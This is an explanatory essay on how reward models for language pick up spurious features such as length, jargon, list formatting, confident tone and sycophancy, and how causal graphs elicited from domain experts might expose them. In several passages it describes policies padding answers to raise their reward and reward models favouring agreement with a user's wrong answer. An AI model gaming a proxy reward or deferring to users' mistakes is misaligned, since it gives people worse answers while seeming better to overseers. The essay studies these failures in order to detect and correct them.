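# Using domain experts' causal knowledge to find spurious features in reward models

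## Reward models, spurious features and causal graphs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by other AI systems, about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's answers. The score is a proxy for quality, so it may also rise with features that tend to accompany good answers without making them good, such as length or a confident tone. Researchers call these spurious features, or shortcuts. One idea for finding them is to ask domain experts, such as physicians for medical answers or attorneys for legal ones, to draw a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and then to check the reward model against it. No published study appears to have done this with human experts and a reward model for language, so the evidence on whether it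 would work comes mostly from related problems.

### From preference pairs to a policy

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which one an annotator judged better. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties these numbers to the labels:

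P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores one point above B, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Because the loss depends only on this difference, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit unchanged. A score of 4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

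The loss also doesn't depend on why a response was chosen. Each label records only that someone chose A over B, so any feature that helps predict the choice will lower the loss, whether or not it is part of why A was better.

The policy is the model that answers prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. In Lambert's notation, the algorithm maximises the policy's average reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model. Developers add this penalty because they know the reward is a proxy. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, and it can be as large for a shift towards more correct diagnoses as for a shift towards longer sentences.

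Preference training is now one stage among several. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but most advice to patients can't be checked this way. The final training stage of DeepSeek's R1 model combined program-based checks with preference-trained reward models for general prompts.

### The medical example and its graph

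Suppose a company trains a reward model for answers to patients' medical questions. The answers in its preference pairs come from writers of uneven competence, some of them clinicians, some lay people, some language models. A writer with medical expertise more often gets the diagnosis right and also more often uses technical vocabulary. Separately, a writer with more room can add warnings about when to seek urgent care, for instance that a headache with fever and a stiff neck should not wait until Monday. As a causal graph:

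- expertise → correct diagnosis → quality
- expertise → technical vocabulary
- length → urgent-care warnings → quality

A causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph or DAG, joins variables by arrows from cause to effect and contains no loops. A missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. This graph has no arrow from technical vocabulary to quality, so an answer that uses "myocardial infarction" is assumed to be exactly as good as the same answer with "heart attack". A physician might object that jargon makes an answer worse for a patient, and add an arrow with a negative effect. The example ignores that possibility and treats vocabulary as purely spurious, meaning that it may change the reward model's score but does not itself make an answer better. A correct diagnosis is a causal feature, because changing it while holding the rest fixed changes the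 answer's true quality.

Which features count as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that relies on the background to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. If the task were to sort the same photographs by the birds' habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the shortcut. Similarly, if the same medical answers were meant for hospital consultants, precise terminology might well be part of a good answer.

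Every causal graph is made up of three basic shapes.

Expertise is a **common cause** of correct diagnoses and technical words, so the two go together although neither affects the other. Suppose half the writers are experts. Experts are right 90% of the time and write technically 80% of the time; for the others the figures are 50% and 20%. Within each group, vocabulary and correctness are independent. Then 82% of the technical answers are correct, against 58% of the plain ones, so observing the vocabulary helps predict whether the diagnosis is correct. If an editor rewrites every answer in technical language without changing the diagnoses, 70% of the answers are correct, the same as before. Textbooks write the 82% as P(correct | technical) and the 70% as P(correct | do(technical)), where "do" marks a variable that somebody has set.

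In a **chain**, length affects quality through the warnings. Giving a writer more room tends to improve the answer, but among answers with the same warnings, longer ones are no better. Length therefore has a partly real role. It would be a mistake to reward length itself, or to penalize it so broadly that answers lose their warnings.

**Common effect.** Suppose the company keeps only answers that are correct or warmly written. Selection is then a common effect of correctness and warmth. Even if the two were unrelated before selection, they are negatively correlated in the dataset, because every cold answer in it is correct, while warm answers may be wrong. A reward model trained on this dataset could learn to penalize warmth.

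Holding the middle variable fixed removes the association between the outer variables in a common cause or a chain, but creates one in a common effect. Adjusting for every available variable can therefore bias the results, so an analyst needs the graph to know which variables not to adjust for.

Observational data on length, warnings and quality alone cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause. If the structure is a chain, more room leads to warnings, as the example assumes, and the warnings improve the answer. If the warnings are a common cause, writers decide on them first, and they make the answer both longer and better. In both cases length predicts quality overall, but not among answers with equal warnings. However, raising the word limit would improve the answers only if the structure is a chain. Finding out which structure is right requires an expert who knows how such answers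 are written, or an experiment.

One can seldom change a single feature of a text without changing others. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, define the ideal counterfactual as the answer that would have resulted had one attribute been different and all other outside circumstances of its production stayed the same. They call producing it intractable and have a language model write an approximation. In an earlier experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write in simple or complex language and then checked a subset of the outputs themselves. The complex answers contained fewer factual errors, but the instruction for complex language also told the model to write "as if you are an expert". Because expertise can affect both vocabulary and correctness, the experiment cannot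 show whether vocabulary itself affects correctness.

### Quality, approval and score

"What causes a high reward?" can mean what makes an answer good (quality), what makes annotators prefer it (approval), or what raises the reward model's output (score). Each of these outcomes has its own causes and its own kind of evidence. Experts in the field may know what drives quality, and preference pairs record approval. One can study the score experimentally by changing an answer and scoring it again.

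Even experts' approval is an imperfect measure of quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and rated each answer on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. On any one criterion, between 39% and 46% of the votes went to an answer that the same clinician had rated no higher than its rival. Most of these were ties; the chosen answer was strictly worse in only 2% to 4% of cases. The clinicians therefore rarely voted against their own safety ratings, but other factors very often decided the vote. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness is hardly a spurious feature in medicine, however, so this result is weaker evidence of error than it may seem.

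Length is the feature for which the distinction matters most. Studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that annotators tend to pick the longer answer, and two experiments suggest that length itself is at least part of the reason. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The experiment measured confidence rather than preference, and most participants had no expertise in the subject.

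In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to pick the better of two legal documents. Across 300 comparisons, the attorneys did so 70.3% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones. When the same attorneys judged again, they picked the better document 43.7% of the time. But Yang and colleagues warn that a longer document may also contain more useful analysis, so the new versions quite possibly differed in substance as well as length.

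If length wins approval without improving the answer, a causal analysis of preference data will correctly identify length as a cause of approval. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the standard framing, in which the prompt is the context, the pair of answers is the treatment and the annotator's preference is the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which an association in such data can be interpreted causally. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to that pair; no hidden factor may influence both which pairs an annotator sees and which answer the annotator prefers; and every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing.

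These conditions are hard to meet in real data. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and also happen to like jargon, so the annotator's expertise (as distinct from the writer's) confounds the comparison. In another, answers that are both complete and succinct almost never occur, so there is little data on the cases that would separate the effect of length from that of content. Even if all the conditions hold, the analysis recovers the effect on the label, which records approval, and better statistics will not turn that into the effect on quality.

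A diagram can easily obscure this distinction. Srivastava and colleagues draw a graph with one node for the learned reward and one for the true reward, which they describe as either the human label or the ground truth. They assume that the true reward depends only on attributes that determine quality. This may be roughly right for a careful annotator, but it probably isn't for the attorneys and clinicians above. The medical example needs separate nodes for the learned reward, human approval and the ground truth, with an arrow from length to approval that bypasses the warnings.

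The opposite error is to treat length as entirely irrelevant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which six judges graded answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. This advantage disappeared across writers, where answer sheets averaging near 520 characters per answer scored 0.868 overall and those near 230 characters scored 0.875. Length was a proxy for how many criteria an answer covered, and terse writers could cover them just as well. In the medical example, the evidence for the arrow from length to warnings is weak. In the data of Elhassan and colleagues, a rule-based classifier found advice to escalate care in 7.5% of the longer responses and 5.1% of the shorter ones, but the same classifier gives rates near 1% when the data are split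 by the length of the case description. The longer responses also failed on accuracy about twice as often, perhaps because they answered harder cases.

An automated test could show that the company's reward model adds half a point when "heart attack" becomes "myocardial infarction", or when an answer grows by a hundred words. Neither the test nor the preference pairs can show whether it should, because that depends on what makes an answer good. A causal graph from physicians would at least provide a possible answer. Building one requires structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, recording and combining experts' judgements. Srivastava and colleagues use a cheaper method, asking a language model which attributes should matter. The physicians also come from the same profession whose votes were so often decided by something other than safety. What can an expert's graph reveal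 about a reward model that preference data and automated tests do not?

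## How reward models come to depend on spurious features

In the medical example, technical vocabulary and length both correlate with the annotators' choices, and a reward model can detect both almost perfectly. Recognising a correct diagnosis takes medical knowledge, and the model will sometimes fail at it. Using any of these features lowers the training loss, so the model learns to reward vocabulary and length as well as correct diagnoses. When developers train a policy on the model's scores, the policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers, which is usually easier than making better diagnoses.

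Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The survey adds that the correlation behind a shortcut can exist in the world or arise from data collection. Experts do use more technical terms, so the link between vocabulary and correctness would appear in any fair sample of medical answers. But the negative link between warmth and correctness appeared only because the company filtered its dataset.

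The survey also lists explanations for why models use shortcuts even when the relevant features are available. The shortcut may be simpler to learn, or it may predict the label better in the given data because the relevant features are noisier. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, and so never learn the relevant feature from them. Developers also build reward models from language models that already represent length and tone internally, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the reward models may inherit and amplify such signals.

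### A noisy detector of correctness

A shortcut can gain weight even if it is the worse predictor. Suppose that in every pair one diagnosis is correct, and that the label always goes to that answer. The reward model has a noisy internal detector of correctness, which points to the labelled answer in 80% of pairs. The longer answer carries the label in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that, given the label, the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with length. Then the best possible predictor adds up the log-odds of the two features:

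log-odds that A is preferred = ± ln(0.8/0.2) ± ln(0.7/0.3) = ± 1.39 ± 0.85

Each sign is plus if the feature points to A and minus if it points to B. When both features point to A, A has a 90% probability of being the labelled answer. When they conflict, the detector's choice has a 63% probability of being the labelled answer. A reward model reaches this optimum by giving an answer 1.39 points if the detector marks it as correct and 0.85 points if it is long.

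A model that ignored length would pick the right answer in 80% of these pairs. The model that uses length would do the same, because the detector's weight (1.39) is larger than length's (0.85), so the model follows the detector whenever the two disagree. But using length lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.45, because the model becomes more confident when the features agree and less confident when they don't. Training minimises the loss, so it gives length a weight, and a test of accuracy on similar pairs would show no difference between the two models.

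A better detector does not remove the problem unless it is perfect. If it agreed with the label in 95% of pairs, its weight would rise to 2.94, but the weight of length would stay at 0.85. This result depends on the assumption of independent mistakes. If the detector already tended to err in favour of long answers, length would add less information and receive less weight.

The policy now gets 0 points for a short wrong answer, 0.85 for a long wrong one, 1.39 for a short correct one and 2.24 for a long correct one. When it can't improve its diagnosis, it can still gain 0.85 points by padding its answer. Real answers also vary continuously in length. If every additional hundred words added 0.85 points, two hundred words of padding would lift a wrong answer above a short correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that policy training greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length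 in the preference data.

### Why more preference data may not help

A million more pairs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.85. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data or a larger model can reduce the error that comes from small samples and crude approximation, but neither removes a spurious correlation that is part of the data.

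The difficulty is greater when two features always vary together. Suppose that in the training pairs each additional urgent-care warning comes with exactly a hundred additional words, and that the reward model's score is a × (number of warnings) + b × (length in hundreds of words). The difference in score between the two answers in a pair is then (a + b) × (difference in warnings). The data can determine the sum a + b, say 1, but not how it divides between the two. Now take a wrong answer and add 300 words of padding, with no warnings:

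| a (warnings) | b (length) | Fit to the training pairs | Change in score from the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | identical | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | identical | +3 |
| 3 | −2 | identical | −6 |

All three rewards rank every training pair the same way and have the same loss. They differ only on answers that break the pattern, and a policy trained to raise its score may well produce such answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "reward confusion" for this failure to separate the true reward from wrong alternatives.

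When several features explain the training data equally well, chance details of training determine which ones a reward model relies on. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. When two of the models had been pretrained from different random starting points, they picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

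Features in real data are seldom perfectly correlated, so enough data could in principle separate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlation hurts in practice. They labelled pairs with a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training set (it was 0.63 in the original dataset). With a correlation of 0.9, the reward model correctly predicted 67.6% of labels on new pairs like those in training and 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%, so about half of the gap existed even without it. Both features were causal in this experiment, so it shows a reward model giving the wrong weights to two causal features. Confusing a causal feature with a spurious one would be at least as harmful.

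*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows in simulated robots that a learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still train a robot that often fails. The study generated 52,326 preference pairs per task from a known true reward. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, against 99.0% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward came to depend on forward movement, and so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In a scratching task, the learned reward had a test accuracy of 92.8%, but the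 robot trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts.

In a third task from the same study, the researchers knew that a robot arm's joint angles and speeds played no part in the true reward. When they removed these inputs, the policy improved drastically, while test accuracy improved only slightly. Experts could contribute similar knowledge about language, but language has no comparable list of inputs to delete.

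### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made length the best-known example of a spurious feature. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, length bias in reward models strongly influenced the outcome of policy training and often outweighed every other feature. Later measurements show that reward models can also favor shorter responses.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded, but none of the five did. The oldest model could not distinguish short correct answers from incorrect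 ones, but it often scored padded correct answers above incorrect ones. Several newer models penalised padding enough to score some incorrect answers above padded correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

Spurious features are often simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type.

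Results on RM-Bench, a test that presents answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, show how much such features can outweigh content. In its Easy comparisons the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons the worse answer does. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. It picked the better answer in 91.3% of the Easy comparisons but only 41.3% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing at random. The model in the noisy-detector example would still be right in 63% of conflicts, whereas style affected this model's choices more than content did. A model twice the size reached 49.8% on Hard.

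In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired answers with copies rewritten to increase one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. They compared reward models' choices between the two versions with the majority vote of three people. The models chose the version with more list structure in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The people were mostly crowd workers, so these results are evidence of what laypeople prefer.

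Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that models turn such small imbalances into exaggerated preferences, which may be right, but the rates alone don't establish it. A 54.4% share corresponds to a weight of only 0.18 on jargon, yet that is enough to put the answer with jargon ahead every time if the two answers are otherwise identical. A high rate on edited pairs therefore shows that a feature has an effect but is little guide to its size, which has to be measured by the difference in scores.

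### Sycophancy and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The model with the 24% rate favoured correct suggestions 96% of the time, so it was not simply ignoring the user. The model with the 63% rate favoured correct suggestions 60% of the time, about as often as wrong ones.

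In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs of responses, people chose the version with the more flattering tone about half the time, and reward models did so at a similar rate. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A reward model can evidently favor responses that defer to a user's mistakes without favoring compliments, so tests for sycophancy need to measure the two separately.

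Replacing human annotators with an AI doesn't reliably help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which was guided by a constitution, a written set of principles. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but sycophancy still had a positive weight in the fitted reward.

Some evidence also counts against blaming preference data for the sycophancy of finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these models were small and learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate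 reward model. Some of their earlier training data also came from larger models that had been through preference training. In all three families, the chosen answers activated an internal "sycophancy direction" more than the rejected ones did, so the preference data did favour sycophancy somewhat. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a fault in a reward model from the behaviour of a policy.

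The bias towards a confident tone is more uniform across reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer, all five models significantly favoured blunt wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a patient's symptoms are ambiguous, a hedged answer may be more accurate than a blunt one.

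### Rewording that preserves the meaning

The tests so far each start from a suspected feature. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead changed the wording of answers in ways that should not affect which one is better, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. They applied 28 of these transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and evaluated ten leading models. Some transformations were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as ten quotation marks around each text or code comments that label the better program "bad".

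In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could pick the correct one by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The best of the seven conventional reward models also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

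Wu and colleagues also trained their own standard reward model, whose accuracy across all transformations fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points in each case, and a language model wrote the paraphrases with no strict guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. The larger losses therefore came from transformations that a patient's question would rarely involve. reWordBench shows that the scores depend on wording, but for most transformations it does not identify the feature responsible.

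Newer tests also contain predictive surface features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict the labels. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest involved length or formatting rather than particular words. In the safety subset, certain apologetic refusals always predicted the label. This isn't necessarily a defect, since refusing can be the right response to a dangerous request.

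### When the correlation reflects real information

The same caution applies to length, because longer answers can also contain more useful content, such as the urgent-care warnings. Liu and colleagues make this point about training data, where a longer or better-formatted chosen answer does no harm if the model's preference stays the same after the length or formatting is neutralised.

A feature's correlation with reward can even have the opposite sign from the model's bias. Fein and colleagues describe some newer reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, as overcorrected, meaning that they tend to penalise padding when correctness is held fixed. Yet across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). Someone who looked only at that correlation would have diagnosed a preference for long answers, and correcting for it would have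 made the actual bias worse.

Attempts to remove the influence of length also show that it carries information. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports one training run that corrected only for length. Accuracy rose by 30 percentage points, to 72.0%, on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, but fell by 41.3 points, to 46.3%, on the Easy ones and by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The correction had largely reversed the length bias and had also removed some genuine signal.

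List structure is a similar case. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, both the reward models and people strongly favoured it, and they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. When the researchers retrained the models to disfavour structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The votes record only approval, so they don't show whether the models' original preference was a fault.

Fein and colleagues could call their length effect a bias because a mathematics answer's length doesn't determine whether it is correct, and because they added the padding themselves. The same reasoning doesn't work for extra words in a medical answer, because distinguishing padding from a necessary warning takes medical knowledge.

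## How a causal graph is elicited from experts

A physician can often tell whether a sentence in a medical answer is padding or a necessary warning. To check a reward model, developers need that knowledge stated in general terms and in enough detail for someone else to test it. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, count an elicitation method as structured if its users prepare a protocol beforehand and follow it. The five protocols they compare are all designed to elicit quantities, such as how long patients will survive after a new cancer treatment. Causal graphs have had less attention, and Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, call the elicitation of causal structure "relatively under-explored". The procedures that do exist come mostly from epidemiology and risk assessment, and none were designed for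 reward models.

### A workshop in four phases

*Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop on online consultations in English general practice, in which patients and staff exchange written messages. The team wanted to know which variables to adjust for when estimating the effects of these consultations. They invited six health care professionals, six researchers, three patients, three health service commissioners and two industry representatives. The group met online for two and a half hours and split into three rooms, each with a mix of participants and a facilitator who had prepared questions.

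The first phase, brainstorming, produces a rough draft. The facilitator asks someone to explain the intervention to the group, then asks what outcomes people expect from it and what determines who receives it. Participants draw arrows and, if possible, write down a reason for each path.

In the refinement phase, the group picks one outcome and starts from a saturated graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. The facilitator goes through the variables in time order, asking which arrows the group can remove and how confident it is that the two variables are not causally related. Starting from a full graph makes sense because leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including it. If the group started from a blank page, nobody could distinguish arrows it had rejected from arrows it had never discussed. The facilitator also asks whether any common causes are missing and repeats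 the exercise for each one added.

Next, in exposition, the researchers present a graph they built from published studies, and the participants correct it. Finally, in reconciliation, the researchers merge the graphs. For one outcome, hospital use, seven confounders (common causes of the intervention and the outcome) came from both the literature and the experts. Six more came only from the literature, and two came only from the experts: patients' command of English and their digital literacy. The final graph kept all fifteen. Nobody voted, so a variable from only one source counted as much as one from both.

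The workshop did not fully follow the planned method. During refinement, the discussion drifted to confounders, and the researchers had to fill in other arrows themselves. They also ran out of time for exposition, so they emailed the literature graphs to participants afterwards. As a result, the experts contributed mainly a list of variables, rather than a considered judgement on each arrow.

An audit of a reward model would also need to include mediators, the variables through which an effect passes. Rodrigues and colleagues dropped the one mediator their participants proposed because they wanted the total effect of an intervention, which a graph can represent without mediators. In the medical example, urgent-care warnings are a mediator between length and quality. A graph without them would show only that length improves answers, and developers might conclude that the reward model is right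 to favour length.

### Anonymous rounds

In an open discussion, people may defer to a senior colleague or stick to an opinion because they have voiced it in public. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. A facilitator collects answers separately, circulates them without names and lets everyone answer again. *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to causal graphs. Its eight health experts worked on the management of tuberculosis among migrants to Australia.

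The modellers and one of the experts first fixed a list of eight variables, such as age, region of origin and current infection. All the experts then practised on a problem about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. It required no medical knowledge, so any mistakes would reveal misunderstandings about causal language. Every survey question had the form "Does X influence Y?" Eight variables make 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. The modellers sorted the variables into four time tiers. Since a later event can't cause an earlier one, they asked only about arrows within a tier or forwards in time, which left 34 questions.

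In the first round the experts answered alone. The facilitator summarised the disagreements, and in the second round everyone could see all the answers and comments. Several experts had noted that blood tests are less reliable in the young and the old. After reading this, one expert changed their "no" on the arrow from age to test result, and another kept theirs but with less confidence.

To combine the answers, Nicholson and colleagues counted each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and kept an arrow if its total was at least +3. If all eight experts vote, at least six must say yes, because five to three gives only +2. Such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Soares and colleagues note that Delphi has no established definition of consensus and that studies have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. In the tuberculosis case, the choice mattered little because many of the positive cut-offs gave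 similar or identical graphs.

Two of the votes went wrong. The experts rejected an arrow from the decision to do a blood test to the test's result, probably because several of them had not realised that "no result" was a possible result. The modellers put the arrow back. The experts also accepted an arrow from region of origin to having a relative with active tuberculosis. Coming from a region doesn't in itself make anyone's relative ill, but families tend to live close together, and the disease spreads through close contact. Nicholson and colleagues defend the arrow as a stand-in for these unlisted common causes, which is reasonable in a model that predicts who is infected. In an audit of a reward model, such an arrow would be a serious mistake, because the same defence would justify an arrow from technical vocabulary to quality.

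BARD, a later online platform, has each participant build a whole graph. Participants start with a few variables around the target, add more in small steps and try the graph out on specific scenarios. They see each other's work only after publishing a first attempt, and the discussion that follows is anonymous and moderated. Building a whole graph gives participants more freedom than a fixed survey, though it presumably makes their graphs harder to combine. Nicholson and colleagues argue that having to draw direct causes explicitly discourages people from mistaking a correlation for a cause, though the tuberculosis vote suggests that it doesn't always prevent the mistake.

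Some teams don't keep their experts anonymous. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, used moderated discussion because many of the relationships were uncontroversial and the events followed a clear order in time. They then described every arrow in words and asked the experts for written comments. This seems a useful safeguard that takes little effort, since a physician who has approved a crowded diagram might well object to the sentence "technical vocabulary makes an answer better for the patient".

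### The catheter-infection graph

*Central venous catheter infections* (Schults, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, a graph of bloodstream infections in patients with a tube in a central vein. The team drafted the graph from the literature and its own earlier work, interviewed 11 clinicians for about 45 minutes each, and then held a workshop with 17 participants. The resulting graph has 30 variables, and an accompanying dictionary defines each one and documents the assumption behind each arrow.

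Thirty variables make 870 ordered pairs, so a team almost has to start from a draft graph. The risk is anchoring, which Soares and colleagues describe as adjusting too little from an initial value. Experts who start with someone else's graph may leave too much of it unchanged. BARD guards against this by having experts make their first attempt privately.

The graph has one node for bacteria in the bloodstream and another for the diagnosis of a catheter infection. Clinicians have to infer the infection from symptoms and laboratory results. They may miss it because nobody ran a test, or blame the catheter for an infection that came from elsewhere. A graph for a reward model needs the same kind of separation, between quality and approval, and it is encouraging that clinicians could work with a variable that nobody observes directly.

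Schults and colleagues left out staffing levels and other hospital-wide factors because they had in mind trials that randomise individual patients. They acknowledge that the omission could confound comparisons between hospitals. They also merged demographic factors into a single node to keep the graph readable. Such merging could cause problems in an audit, because developers could not tell from a node called "style" whether to test length, vocabulary or headings. Rodrigues and colleagues advise making variables specific and measurable, for example "years of schooling" instead of "education".

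### Questions for a clinician

The medical example has six variables: the writer's expertise, the correctness of the diagnosis, technical vocabulary, length, urgent-care warnings and quality. They make 30 ordered pairs. Putting expertise in the first time tier, quality in the last and the other four in between leaves 21 questions. Placing length before warnings would remove a few more, but it would also assume that more room leads to more warnings, which the questions are partly meant to test.

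Only some of these questions need a clinician. Four are about whether a feature of the answer affects its quality, and those require medical knowledge. The people who collected the answers probably know more than clinicians about how expertise affects vocabulary. Patients may be the best judges of whether jargon stops them from understanding an answer.

An interviewer could ask, "Do good answers have this?" or "Would changing only this make the answer better for the patient?" If the example's graph is right, a well-informed clinician would reply as follows:

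| Feature | Do good answers tend to have this? | Would adding only this make the answer better for the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent-care warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Technical vocabulary | Yes | No |
| Greater length | Yes | No |

The first question can't separate causal features from spurious ones. A clinician can reasonably say yes to vocabulary, because technical answers in the example are correct more often. The second question is about what would happen if an editor changed only the words, which would not correct any diagnoses.

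Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) report in *DoWhy* that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, based on their work with users of a causal-analysis library. Some of that confusion may come from the questions experts are asked. They suggest letting experts respond to what-if scenarios, or state constraints such as "A has no direct effect on B", instead of drawing a full graph. They also doubt that a graph over raw text would be meaningful, so the variables have to be features a person can recognise, such as tone.

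The word "only" matters because "Does length influence quality?" has two correct answers, depending on whether the extra words include warnings. The interviewer should ask about each case separately. Even then, a clinician may picture a longer answer as a more thorough one, so showing two versions side by side would probably help. The phrase "for the patient" matters too, because a clinician who just says which answer is preferable is reporting approval. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, approval often depended on things other than safety.

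The interviewer should also record whether the change would make the answer better or worse, how sure the clinician is, and why. An arrow has no sign or size, so the graph alone would not show whether jargon helps or hinders patients.

### Asking about the pairs that fail a test

A causal graph makes predictions that can be tested against data. For example, if extra length improves an answer only by adding warnings, then longer answers should be no better than shorter ones with the same warnings. *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025) uses statistical tests of such predictions to find pairs of variables where the graph lacks an arrow or has a superfluous one. The expert can then remove the superfluous arrows and add the missing ones, using domain knowledge to decide the direction of each new arrow. The method also ranks the missing arrows by how much they affect the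 graph's overall fit to the data, so an expert with little time can start with the most important.

In simulations, this procedure outperformed learning from data alone when the expert oriented at least two in three new arrows correctly. Random guesses would be right half the time, so the requirement is modest, but we can't tell from simulations whether real experts meet it. Ankan and Textor used a language model as the expert in their proof of concept.

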